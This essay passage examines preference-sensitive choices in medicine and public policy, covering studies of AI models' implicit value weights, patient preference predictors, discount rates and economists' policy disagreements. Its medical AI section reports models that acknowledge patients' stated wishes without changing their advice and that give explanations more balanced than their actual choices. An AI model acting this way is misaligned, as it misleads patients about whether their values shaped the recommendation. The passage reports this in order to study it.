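Here *p* is how often the model chose the first option in a case. Each Δ measures how much better that option does than the other on one of the four values, from −2 to 2, and each *w* is the weight the model's answers imply for that value. A model that consistently chooses the option that better respects the patient's wishes, even when the other option is fairer or safer, gets a high *w*_A. The researchers then converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100 percent.

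The physicians as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7 percent. Eight of the twelve models were no further from the group's overall profile than most individual physicians were. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy only 6 to 13 percent. The stories state what the patient or the patient's representative wants, so a low share for autonomy probably means a model often recommends something else.

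The exact shares are less reliable than the finding about consistency, because they depend on the labels. When other physicians relabeled the cases, pairs of them agreed only 59 percent of the time, and the new labels changed the top value for six of the twelve models. The ranking of models by how closely they resembled the physicians changed much less. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centers, so they may not represent American doctors, let alone patients. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, paid for part of the research.

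The models' written explanations were more balanced than their choices. The explanations usually mentioned most of the values on both sides, but the models still recommended the same option as before. A patient who read one could easily think the model had nearly recommended the other option, when it would almost never have done so.

### What happens when patients state a preference

A model's firm priorities would be less of a problem if its recommendations changed when patients said what they wanted. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, the physician Sanjay Basu (2026) tested this with four models, using two cases based on notes from Medicaid, the American insurance program for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added one of twelve statements to each case, such as "Quality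 of life matters more than length of life," or stated no preference. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5.

Basu had decided in advance whether each of eight statements should make the recommendation more or less aggressive. For example, the score should be lower for a patient who wants the safest option and higher for one who will put up with a lot to live longer.

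| | Score with no stated preference | Average change, in points | Changed in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

Before a patient said anything about her wishes, GPT-5.2 would give her bolder advice than Claude or Gemini would. Every model changed its advice somewhat when patients stated their values, and statements about risk and quality of life had the largest effects. But the changes averaged only 13 to 27 percent of the largest possible change. (The article also gives a figure of 3 to 7 percent, which doesn't fit its measurements.) The models still marked the patient's values as acknowledged every time a patient had stated any.

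A small change in a recommendation is sometimes correct, although Basu treats the small changes as a form of misalignment. If a man with chest discomfort says he prefers natural remedies, a good doctor will still want to rule out a heart attack. How far a preference should move a recommendation depends on how close the options are, and the study includes no independent judgment of that. The scale also limits some models more than others. A model that starts at 2 can become only one point less aggressive, while DeepSeek started at 3 and could move two points either way.

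The few failures to move in the expected direction are harder to excuse. Basu's pilot study used only two cases, asked each question once, and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice. Companies have since released newer models. The study does show that a model can acknowledge a preference without changing its advice, so a patient shouldn't take "I've considered your preference for comfort" as evidence that the advice has changed.

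Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive. Telling it to list the patient's values before answering made its recommendations change slightly less. Having it score each treatment against several criteria, or state its own default priorities first, raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four of eight to five. None of the improvements was statistically significant. A table that scores treatments against criteria also lets a patient see which score she disagrees with.

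### One adviser for millions of patients

Doctors also have priorities that patients don't share, and Wennberg's work suggests that local medical opinion often decides who has an operation, so it may seem unfair to hold an AI adviser to a higher standard. A hypothetical example shows when one consistent adviser would do better or worse than a mix of doctors. Suppose that, if well informed, 80 of every 100 men with a certain condition would choose monitoring and 20 would choose surgery, but that patients always follow the advice they get.

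| Who gives the advice | Men who get the treatment they wouldn't have chosen |
|---|---|
| Doctors, half of whom always recommend surgery and half monitoring | 50 of 100 |
| One model that always recommends monitoring | 20 of 100 |
| One model that always recommends surgery | 80 of 100 |
| An adviser that correctly finds out what each man wants | 0 of 100 |

A consistent model can therefore be an improvement if its recommendations happen to match what most informed patients want, but it would still fail the same 20 men every time. With a mixture of doctors, a man who wants surgery has an even chance of seeing one who recommends it, and a fair chance of finding one if he asks for a second opinion. A second opinion from the same model adds very little. Chandak and colleagues point out that patients who rely on a model have no equivalent of choosing another doctor or hearing a medical team disagree.

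A single model would also remove the evidence that exposed the problem, the differences in treatment rates between similar places. Rapid City's lumpectomy rate looked strange only because other cities had higher ones. If doctors everywhere followed the same model, the rates could become as uniform as those for hip fracture repair, and that uniformity might look like good medicine. Researchers could discover a mismatch with patients' preferences only by comparing the rates with what informed patients choose.

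An AI model is much easier to examine and change than a profession. Researchers can give it 50 dilemmas in an afternoon, and a company that finds a bad default can change it for everyone at once, while surgeons have kept their habits through decades of published criticism. A group of specialists has proposed that medical AI carry labels disclosing its default values, like the nutrition labels on food. Basu's results suggest that one label per model may not be enough, since GPT-5.2 was a full point more aggressive in the heart case than in the cancer case.

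Consulting several models is another possible safeguard. Chandak and colleagues found no clear sign that the twelve models' priorities were less varied than the physicians', so a second model might well give different advice. But they note that someone would have to choose which models to include and how to count their votes, which also involves values. For preference-sensitive care, a vote has the further problem that it reflects the priorities most common among the models, when the patient needs advice based on her own.

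### Predicting what a patient would choose

Some patients can't tell anyone what they want, and AI might be able to estimate their values as well as provide the medical facts. In 2024, the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized patient preference predictor, which they called technically feasible and ethically desirable. Developers would train a language model on material such as a person's emails, social media posts and past medical decisions. If she later became unconscious, the model would estimate which treatment she would have chosen. Earlier proposals relied on what patients of a similar age and background tend to want, while this one is meant to capture her individual preferences.

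The argument for such a predictor is that somebody has to make the decision, and relatives often guess wrong. To test it fairly, researchers could ask people what they would want in various situations, withhold the answers from both the predictor and the relatives, and see whose guesses came closer. In Basu's experiment, which didn't test a predictor, three of the four models sometimes failed to adjust their recommendations properly even when the question stated the patient's preference. A system could therefore predict a woman's values correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment.

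Some people may not have preferences to predict. A predictor might correctly forecast what a patient in the Philadelphia study would choose on a particular form, but that choice could reflect the form as much as the patient.

A predictor could also be accurate about a choice that rests on a mistake. Healthy people expect to be miserable on dialysis, but most dialysis patients aren't. Suppose a healthy woman has often told her friends that she could never live like that. A model trained on her messages may correctly predict that she would refuse dialysis, but her refusal would rest on a false belief about how it feels. Her family needs to know what she would choose if she understood what life on dialysis is like, and her messages may reveal little about that.

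Even if developers solved all these problems and the predictor were never wrong, it would not have the right to decide for patients who can decide for themselves. Suppose it predicts that Groll's patient Bob will refuse his feeding tube, and the doctors leave the tube out without asking him. Bob gets the treatment he would have chosen, but he hasn't refused the tube. The doctors have acted on information about him instead of his decision.

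Asking Bob also gives him a chance to think again and do something nobody expected. If he refuses the tube, the doctors have to follow his refusal even if the predictor indicated that he would accept it, because his right to refuse is based on respect for him as a person.

A prediction can still be useful to a competent patient as a suggestion. An adviser might tell a man, "You've said you hate hospitals and don't worry much about small risks, so monitoring may suit you," and the man can correct the adviser if that's wrong. But the adviser is then acting as the Emanuels' interpretive physician, who may shape a patient's values while claiming only to describe them. The bioethicists Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, whom Basu quotes, warn that language models may subtly steer patients in this way while the patients' values are still forming.

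The predictor is most useful for patients who can't make their own decisions. Someone else must then try to work out what the patient would have wanted, and an accurate prediction is good evidence of that, as a letter or a remembered conversation would be. But greater accuracy alone doesn't justify replacing a relative, such as the patient's sister, with the predictor. A patient can choose in advance whether a program, her sister, or her sister with the program's advice should decide for her. Some people would prefer their sister even if she made more mistakes than the program. A doctor who can still talk to the patient should ask which she prefers.

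## What it means for a policy question to be preference-sensitive

Governments also choose between options that are each better in some respects, and the medical definition of preference-sensitivity applies fairly easily to their choices. A policy question is preference-sensitive if reasonable differences in how people weigh values change which option ranks first, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

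Suppose a government is deciding whether to close a forest to logging, and everyone accepts that closing it would save a rare bird and eliminate a certain number of jobs. If it would eliminate two jobs, hardly anyone would object to closing the forest. If it would eliminate twenty thousand, hardly anyone would support it. The question is preference-sensitive only in between, at five hundred jobs for example, where two people could agree about the bird and the jobs and still disagree about closing the forest.

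The policy counterpart of effective care is an option that is best under nearly any reasonable set of priorities. If a city finds lead in one of its two reservoirs, and the other can supply everyone at the same cost, officials don't need to ask residents about their priorities before switching. Some residents may object because they don't believe the tests, but that doesn't make the question preference-sensitive. Pilkington, Caplan and Parsi (2025) point out in *In an Age of Anti-Intellectualism, What is the Value of Expertise?* that bioethicists generally accept that people may be experts on their own values. This doesn't make them experts on medical science. A parent can want healthy children and still be mistaken in thinking that lead is harmless.

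### Tornado politics and abortion politics

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2007) drew a similar distinction in *Values*, a chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*. He argued that the role of science in a decision depends on how far people agree about values and how uncertain the facts are. In the first scenario of his thought experiment, a tornado is approaching a group of people. *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007), a Pannell Discussions post by the economist David Pannell, gives them two options. They can hide in the basement, which is fairly safe, or cross open ground to a shelter, which is completely safe if they get there in time. Everyone wants to survive, so they can decide almost entirely from a good forecast of the tornado's path and timing.

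In the second scenario, a community is deciding whether to allow non-essential abortions. Scientific findings might influence a few people, but most will decide on moral or religious grounds, and each side will use whatever findings support its case. Pannell concludes that science can help resolve uncertainty but not conflicting values.

The tornado case is simple because the group has only one aim. If one of them had a broken leg and couldn't reach the shelter in time, the others would have to decide whether to leave without him, and they couldn't work that out from even a perfect forecast.

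Pielke's contrast also covers how people behave, which the ranking test does not. In Pannell's summary, people in tornado politics use information to compare their options, while people in abortion politics use it to justify decisions they have already made. But a town's residents could discuss a preference-sensitive question calmly and with curiosity about the facts, as many patients do, and people can also be stubborn about a question that evidence could settle. How often political disputes are really about values is a separate question, which researchers have to study by asking people why they disagree.

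Experts can take several roles in these disputes. In a podcast from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), Pielke described the science arbiter, such as a member of a vaccine approval committee, and the advocate, who tries to narrow the choice to the option she prefers. He contrasted the advocate with the "honest broker of policy alternatives," who tells policymakers what they could do rather than what they should. The honest broker is much like the Emanuels' informative physician.

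Pielke worried most about experts who argue for a policy while pretending to speak only for science. According to The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, he called them "stealth issue advocates" and thought they would eventually weaken public confidence in science. They encourage the public to make the error that Veatch called the generalization of expertise. People who say "follow the science" can encourage the same error without meaning to deceive anyone. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* notes the slogan's use in debates about COVID vaccine mandates. A trial can show how well a vaccine prevents illness, but whether a hospital should fire a nurse who refuses it also depends on how much her freedom to refuse is worth.

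### Who should choose the ends

The sociologist Max Weber gave a classic version of this argument in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, using medicine as one of his examples. Doctors assume that they should preserve life and reduce suffering, but as doctors they do not ask whether or when life is worth living. Likewise, he said, scientists can argue for a means only once someone has chosen the end. He compared people's conflicting ultimate values to warring gods, and thought research could not show which values to choose.

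Weber still thought scientists could tell people which means an end requires and what side effects to expect, and could make them face facts inconvenient for their own party. They could also show people which deeper commitments their position fits and which it contradicts. This goes well beyond reporting data and resembles the work of the interpretive physician. Weber did not want professors to recommend a political position from the lectern, where students could not answer back. He thought the most unfair way to do so was to claim "to let the facts speak for themselves."

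In *The Ethic of Responsibility*, Hanemaayer (2019) applies Weber to modern medicine, using a blog post by the oncologist James Salwitz. A 57-year-old man with curable colon cancer wanted to avoid a colostomy, even though this would make the cancer more likely to spread. He asked what Salwitz would recommend to a friend. Salwitz would tell a friend to have the full operation. But when he asked himself what he would do as the patient, with the same knowledge of colon cancer, he was stunned to find that he might take the risk.

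The division of labor does not require Weber's strong view that ultimate values can never be reconciled. Perhaps some values really are better than others, and good arguments can show it. Scientists would still have no special authority over values unless their training taught them those arguments.

The political scientist Robert Dahl used a similar argument against rule by experts, which he called guardianship after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*. Defenders of guardianship compare the state to a patient and argue that since we trust doctors with our health, we should trust experts with the government. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, replied that a patient who follows her doctor's advice has not given the doctor the power to decide whether she will have the treatment. He quoted an old saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top." Governments also enforce their decisions, with prison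 if necessary, so giving experts control of the government is a much bigger step than trusting a surgeon.

Dahl then argued that knowing how to achieve goals does not qualify anyone to choose them. Good ends conflict, and resources are limited. Greater economic equality may weaken incentives, the young may have to pay for benefits for the old, and protecting a wilderness may eliminate mining and timber jobs. He wrote that evidence is necessary for such decisions but never sufficient. In an essay adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl wrote that guardians would need knowledge of the means, moral knowledge, and the virtue to pursue the public good.

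He had two other objections to guardianship. One was that experts are often unsure about the means too, such as how best to help the homeless. This objection would be weaker if forecasts were much better. The other was that power corrupts, which is a good reason not to let experts rule but little reason not to listen to them. Only the argument about trade-offs would apply to experts who were honest and always right about consequences.

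If experts shouldn't choose the ends, citizens might choose them and leave the means to experts. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended such a division. A critical blog post, Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017), reports his argument that typical citizens are competent to think about what their government should aim at, but would have to become experts in economics, sociology and political science to know which policies would achieve it.

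Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, says that this arrangement keeps citizens "in the driver's seat" as long as everyone else faithfully pursues the aims they choose. He doesn't deny that some people have better moral judgment than others, but he argues that citizens disagree too much about values to have a public standard for identifying those people, and that giving some people extra power would favor their interests. Citizens must also decide how much of one aim to give up for another, because a legislator needs more than a list of goals, as did a physician whose patient wanted both a longer life and a comfortable one. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, adds that citizens may not choose aims that violate the values behind democracy, which he thinks also support basic liberal rights.

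Christiano originally thought it was enough for officials and experts to pursue the citizens' aims, whether or not the citizens could tell. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable grounds to be confident that they are doing so. Citizens can't check the economics themselves, but rival parties, interest groups and other experts can warn them when a party relies on bad science.

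The economist Robin Hanson (2000) would separate the two jobs more sharply. His *Futarchy* proposes a form of government with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs." Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and people would bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. A policy that the market clearly favored would become law. A new tariff, for example, would fail if traders expected the measure to reach 105 with it and 108 without it. The organizers would cancel the bets about the option not taken and settle the others after measuring welfare.

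Hanson argued that betting markets would use expert knowledge better than governments do, because people who know little either stay out or lose their money. He cited markets that had predicted American elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts. Those markets predicted things that people could measure fairly soon, and a market on national welfare decades from now would be much harder to run well.

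Hanson said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that democracy aggregates both values and information, and that he wanted to replace only the part that handles information. But his proposal depends heavily on how welfare is defined. He suggested the definition could include happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment as well as wealth. If the representatives left out leisure, the markets would favor policies as if free time were worthless, much as Watson for Oncology ranked treatments as if only disease-free survival mattered.

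### A thousand dollars in a hundred years

Climate policy shows how a value judgment can end up inside a technical number. Governments that compare future costs and benefits with present ones usually mark down the future ones by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, called the social discount rate. At a rate of *r*, a harm of $1,000 in 100 years counts today as

$1,000 / (1 + *r*)^100

A benefit of $1,000 a hundred years from now is worth about $249 today if the discount rate is 1.4 percent, and about $5 if it is 5.5 percent. Much of the cost of cutting emissions comes early and much of the benefit comes late, so the choice of discount rate can decide whether a policy looks sensible or absurd.

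The best-known dispute about the rate followed the *Stern Review*, a report on the economics of climate change by the economist Nicholas Stern. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Stern's central rate as 1.4 percent and the long-term rate of his critic William Nordhaus as 4.5 percent. At Nordhaus's rate, the $1,000 harm counts as about $12. A government that used Stern's rate would be willing to spend about twenty times as much to prevent it.

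Some governments build their rate from a formula called the Ramsey Rule:

discount rate = δ + η × *g*

The last term, *g*, is a forecast of how fast consumption per person will grow. The first, δ, is pure time preference, or how much less people's well-being counts for each year later that it comes. No measurement can show which value of δ is right. If δ is zero, a person's well-being a century from now counts as much as the same well-being today, and if δ is 1.5 percent, it counts for less than a quarter as much.

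The remaining term, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. The higher η is, the less weight future people get if they will be richer than we are. Choosing η is mostly an ethical judgment about inequality, though economists also use η to describe people's attitudes to risk, which they can study.

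An invented pair of economists shows how much each part can matter:

| | δ | η | *g* | Discount rate | $1,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Ben | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $5 |
| Anna, with Ben's forecast | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125 |
| Ben, with Anna's forecast | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18 |

Anna and Ben disagree about growth, but resolving that would leave most of the gap between their discount rates. Suppose they both accept growth of 2 percent, and a measure costs $50 now for every $1,000 of harm it prevents in a century. Anna should support it and Ben should oppose it, so the question is preference-sensitive, provided that both sets of values are reasonable. Both should support the measure if it cost $3 and oppose it if it cost $1,100. The effect of a change in the growth forecast also depends on values. Moving from Anna's forecast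 to Ben's adds 0.7 percentage points to her rate but 1.4 to his, because his η is higher.

Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about what the discount rate should represent. Stern based it on ethics and Nordhaus on actual investment returns. The argument for Nordhaus's approach is that a little over $12, invested at 4.5 percent, grows to $1,000 in a century. If a government spends $100 now to prevent $1,000 of harm a century from now, it seems to have wasted money that could have made future people much richer.

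The observed rate of return on investments is a fact, and it would be foolish to ignore it, but it doesn't settle how a government should treat people who haven't been born. The argument works best if someone actually invests the money and passes it on to the people who suffer the harm, which nobody can promise. It also assumes that money can make up for the harm, which is doubtful if the harm is a flooded city or an extinct species.

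Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 researchers who had published on discounting in leading economics journals to find out where experts disagreed, and 185 gave numerical answers. The table sorts the questions by whether they mainly call for a forecast or a value judgment.

| | Mainly | Median answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per person (*g*) | Forecast | 1.6% | −2 to 5% |
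| Long-term risk-free interest rate | Forecast | 2% | 0 to 6% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | Value judgment | 0.5% | 0 to 8% |
| Loss of value as people get richer (η) | Value judgment | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Weight on justice to future generations, as against market returns | Value judgment | 70% | 0 to 100% |
| Recommended discount rate | Both | 2% | 0 to 10% |

The experts disagreed about δ and about how much weight to give justice and market returns. The most common answer for δ was zero, but the average was 1.1 percent. Experts who put all the weight on justice recommended a discount rate about 2 percentage points lower than those who put it all on market returns. Four-fifths thought both should count.

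Yet they agreed more about the final number than about the reasons for it. Seventy-seven percent could accept a rate of 2 percent, and 92 percent could accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. Fifty-eight percent could accept Stern's rate, and 31 percent could accept Nordhaus's. Few seem to have used the Ramsey Rule alone. Only 36 recommended the rate the rule gave when applied to their own answers, and the average recommendation was 1.2 percentage points below the rule's. Many of their comments mentioned things the rule leaves out, such as uncertainty about growth and the growing scarcity of natural goods.

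A government could reasonably adopt a 2 percent discount rate as a compromise, but it shouldn't treat the figure as a scientific finding. Combining experts' differing growth forecasts makes sense because their errors may partly cancel out. But if one expert thinks future people matter as much as people alive today and another thinks they matter less, the average of their views doesn't estimate anything either was trying to measure. Drupp and colleagues note that the right way to combine experts' answers depends on whether the experts disagree about values or are uncertain about forecasts, and that there is no accepted method.

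Drupp and colleagues defend asking experts on the grounds that experts have thought about these complicated questions far more than most people. This is a good reason to listen to their arguments about δ, but not to let them choose it for everyone else. The experts also weren't typical of the people a global policy affects. Of the 183 whose details the researchers report, 167 were men and only 14 worked outside Europe and the Americas. Those in Europe recommended 1.9 percent on average, while those elsewhere recommended 2.6 percent.

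Under Christiano's model, citizens would choose δ and η, because these numbers set trade-offs between aims. But candidates don't campaign on η, the elasticity of marginal utility. An official could instead ask people how much they would give up to spare their great-grandchildren a given loss, and work out δ and η from their answers. Otherwise, economists' own values will probably determine both numbers.

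### Many people, one policy

The analogy between policy and medicine has worked fairly well so far, but a patient has only her own values to consult. Even if they conflict or are unsettled, she can think about them and make up her mind. A policy question involves many people whose values conflict, and someone has to combine them.

People's preferences may not combine into a single ranking. For example, three equally large groups could agree on all the facts about a forest but want different things from it.

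| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikers | Preserve it | Log part of it | Mine it |
| Loggers | Log part of it | Mine it | Preserve it |
| Miners | Mine it | Preserve it | Log part of it |

The hikers and miners prefer preservation to logging, the hikers and loggers prefer logging to mining, and the loggers and miners prefer mining to preservation. Each option therefore loses to another by two to one, and the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each group's ranking is consistent. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the legislature first votes between preservation and logging and then puts the winner against mining, mining wins. If it first votes between logging and mining and then puts the winner against preservation, preservation wins.

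Political theorists call this a voting cycle. It is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that experts could find out what the public wants and then work out how to achieve it, because in a cycle there is no single thing the public wants. Christiano says that cycles don't trouble him much, because he thinks democracy exists to give people equal power when they disagree about justice and the common good, rather than to discover a collective will. Voters still have to deal with cycles, but they can use fair procedures to do so.

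His reply resembles the President's Commission's view that respect for patients matters more than whether they are the best judges of their own good. But the political version has a drawback that the medical one doesn't, because the majority's choice binds everyone. A woman who wants a lumpectomy can have one even if most other women would choose a mastectomy, but a citizen who wants to preserve the forest can't keep a forest of her own if she loses the vote. She had an equal say, but rights protect her from only some of the things a majority might do.

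Combining values also requires deciding whose values to include. A patient usually lives with the results of her own choice, but the people who would suffer the $1,000 harm in a hundred years mostly don't exist yet, so nobody can ask them how they weigh it. Present voters have to decide for them, and those voters have an interest in giving the future little weight.

### When people care about the means

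Ends and means are also harder to separate in politics. The American philosopher John Dewey argued that we can't sensibly choose an end before we know what it would take to reach it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want more. Even if the pork is delicious, anyone who considered the loss of the houses would reject this way of getting it.

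Patients care about means too, since surgery and radiation feel quite different even when they cure equally well. In politics the means can be laws, taxes, police and punishments, and people often have moral views about these regardless of what they achieve. Suppose everyone in a city wants fewer road deaths. An expert reports that cameras on every street would save the most lives for the money, speed bumps somewhat fewer, and random breath tests fewer still. A resident who hates surveillance could accept all of this and still want fewer deaths, yet vote for speed bumps.

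Weber told his students that if an end required means they felt bound to reject, they would have to choose between the end and the means, and that a scientist could only show them that they faced this choice. So a discussion of means, which was supposed to be left to the experts, can raise a new question about values.

Defenders of a political division of labor can answer that people should count their views about means among their aims. Christiano's "values" include procedural ones such as rights. Hanson's longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, lets the definition of welfare include actions that people consider good or bad regardless of their results. The city could then subtract something from its welfare measure for every camera.

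In principle, residents could state their values and leave experts to choose the policy, but the residents would have to say in advance how bad each possible means would be, including some that nobody has proposed yet. They probably don't know. Many people form a view about street cameras only when the council plans to put one outside their house, just as many patients first think about feeding tubes when someone hands them a form. A city that wanted to follow its residents' values would have to ask them about road deaths, show them what the experts suggest, and then ask them again.

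## How much policy disagreement is about values

When a city's residents argue about street cameras, some may object to surveillance itself, while others doubt that cameras save lives. People who call most policy questions "value-laden" suggest that political disagreements are mostly about values, like the objection to surveillance. But the claim can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

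The claim that policy is about values can mean that every policy choice presupposes some value. This is true, but it doesn't show that people disagree about those values. A city that stops using a reservoir with lead in it assumes that poisoning people is bad, but the choice is easy because nobody in the city disputes that.

The claim can also mean that people disagree about policies because their values differ. Researchers can test this causal claim with surveys and experiments.

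Or it can mean that the best option changes with reasonable differences in values, which makes the question preference-sensitive. Whether a question is preference-sensitive depends on the options and their consequences, not on what people are arguing about. Suppose a bus lane would save each bus rider ten minutes a day and cost each driver five. Reasonable people could weigh riders against drivers differently, so the question is preference-sensitive. Yet two neighbors might quarrel only because one misread the plan and thinks drivers would lose half an hour. In a town where everyone takes the bus, there might be no quarrel.

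### The case for facts

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, the economist Milton Friedman (1966) argued that disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, disagreed about economic policy mainly because they predicted different effects, rather than because they held different basic values. He thought research could in principle remove differences in prediction, but that over basic values people "can ultimately only fight."

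Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. He argued that supporters and opponents both wanted everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predicted that a legal minimum would reduce poverty by raising low pay, while opponents predicted that it would increase poverty by putting people out of work. Friedman expected agreement about the consequences to produce substantial, but not complete, consensus. He also said that his claim was itself factual and that evidence could refute it.

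In the 1960s, the political scientist Donald Stokes made a related point about elections. On what he called valence issues, such as corruption, nearly all voters want the same thing, and parties compete over who can deliver it. On position issues, voters want different things.

But people who share a goal can still disagree about how much of it to give up for something else, as with the minimum wage. Suppose 1,000 teenagers earn the minimum, and a 10 percent increase causes 10 of them to lose their jobs. The other 990 get a raise, so there are 99 raises for each lost job. If 30 lose their jobs, there are only about 32 raises for each lost job. The table shows who would support the increase, leaving out its effects on employers and customers.

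| How many raises it takes to make up for one lost job | If 10 lose their jobs | If 30 lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Support | Support |
| 50 | Support | Oppose |
| 200 | Oppose | Oppose |

All three people want poor teenagers to be better off. Better research could change the mind of the person in the middle row, but the other two would change theirs only if it produced a very different forecast.

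In *Regulatory Moneyball*, a Foreign Affairs article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013) argued that facts also decide many disputes about regulation. He used the example of a limit on ozone in the air: nobody can tell from values alone whether to lower it from 75 parts per billion to 70, or to 20. He thought that clear evidence often brings people with different values to the same conclusion, because most of them will support a rule that saves many lives at little cost and oppose one that costs a lot and does little good. He accepted that values matter on some of the largest issues. His later book, *The Cost-Benefit Revolution*, seems to go further. According to its publisher, it argues that our major disagreements "really involve facts, not values."

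Sunstein is right about lopsided cases. Suppose the most that reasonable people would spend to prevent one death ranges from $5 million to $20 million. They would all accept a rule that costs $1 million per death prevented and reject one that costs $100 million. They would disagree about a rule that costs $10 million, and an agency that uses a single dollar figure for a life decides that question for them.

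The ozone example probably includes both situations. The first cuts in pollution tend to be cheap and do a lot of good, while later ones cost more and do less. So whether to tighten a very loose limit may be a question of fact, but exactly where to stop is preference-sensitive.

### What economists disagree about

If Friedman was right, economists who support a policy should make different predictions from those who oppose it. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested this by surveying specialists at 40 leading American research universities. Replies came from 65 labor economists and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending. They rated policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favor), estimated relevant quantities, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, and answered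 four questions about values, such as how they weighed equality against efficiency.

The economists reached a strong consensus on only one of the 13 policy proposals, a higher gasoline tax. On a typical proposal, their answers were about as spread out as if they were spaced evenly along the scale.

These differences were more closely related to values than to factual estimates. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the typical correlation between an answer about values and a view on policy was 0.53 for labor economists and 0.35 for public economists. The typical correlation between a factual estimate and a view on policy was only 0.18 for labor economists and 0.13 for public economists, and it was barely higher when the fact was directly relevant to the policy.

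The next table shows how much of the variation in economists' views on six of the proposals Fuchs and colleagues could account for.

| Proposal | Values alone | Factual estimates alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 51% | 2.5% | 51% |
| Raise welfare benefits (labor economists) | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| End affirmative action | 28% | 20% | 36% |
| Expand tax-favored retirement accounts | 19% | 18% | 31% |
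| Have states, not localities, fund schools | 11% | 24% | 27% |
| Require individual retirement savings accounts | 2% | 9% | 10% |

The evidence on Friedman's own example, the minimum wage, contradicted him. Economists' values accounted for half the variation in their views on it, and adding their estimates of job losses explained no more. The earlier example of the teenagers suggests one reason. Half of the labor economists thought that a 10 percent increase would reduce teenage employment by between 0 and 3 percent. Someone who thinks ten raises make up for one lost job would oppose the increase only if she expected a loss of about 9 percent or more, so disagreements within the economists' range wouldn't affect her view. But Fuchs and colleagues mention a survey by Robert Whaples in which labor economists who expected larger job losses were less supportive of an increase, though Whaples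 did not account for differences in values.

Friedman also thought that different predictions explained disputes about trade unions. By the 1990s, labor economists largely agreed that unions raise their members' wages by about 10 to 15 percent. Fuchs and colleagues thought this was probably because the economist H. Gregg Lewis had spent many years reconciling conflicting studies. Yet the economists still disagreed about a proposal to make unions easier to form, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 24 to 65. They also disagreed about how unions affect productivity, so a Friedman supporter could attribute the policy disagreement to that.

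Predictions did matter for some proposals. Economists who thought that state funding would raise test scores tended to favor it, and these estimates predicted their views on it better than their values did. Economists who thought that discrimination by employers caused more of the pay gap between men and women were less willing to end affirmative action.

The survey may understate how much facts matter. Economists could have interpreted the same factual question differently, which would weaken the apparent connection between their answers and their policy views. The researchers also measured values by combining four answers, but for some proposals they had only one estimate of one fact. They may have left out facts that mattered, since much of the variation remained unexplained, particularly among public economists.

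### Fairness, efficiency and taxes

Members of the public might disagree more about facts than economists do, because they know less economics. In *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), the economist Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed large representative samples of Americans about income tax and the estate tax, which the government collects on large inheritances. She asked what they knew about these taxes, how they thought the taxes affected the economy, and what they considered fair. She then estimated how much each answer contributed to the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' views.

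| Reason for Republicans' lower support | Mainly | Share of gap, income tax | Share of gap, estate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners are entitled to keep their income | Value judgment | 21% | |
| It is unfair to tax parents' estates | Value judgment | | 27% |
| Parents should be free to pass on wealth, even if children start out unequal | Value judgment | | 14% |
| Inequality is not a serious problem | Both | 21% | 12% |
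| Less trust in government | Both | 23% | About 20% |
| Tax cuts for the rich help everyone | Prediction | 8% | |
| Higher taxes hurt the economy | Prediction | 7% | 4% |
| Unexplained | | 18% | 19% |

Stantcheva concluded that the parties differ mainly over what is fair and how they see the government, rather than over what taxes do to the economy. The breakdown in the second column, which is not hers, supports a more cautious reading. Someone who distrusts the government may be predicting that it will waste the money, and her measure of whether inequality is a serious problem combined people's judgments with their beliefs about how unequal the country is. For the income tax, clear value judgments account for 21 percent of the gap between the parties and clear predictions for 15 percent, while 44 percent could be either. The estate tax is much more clearly a dispute about values, since clear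 value judgments account for 41 percent of that gap and clear predictions for 4 percent.

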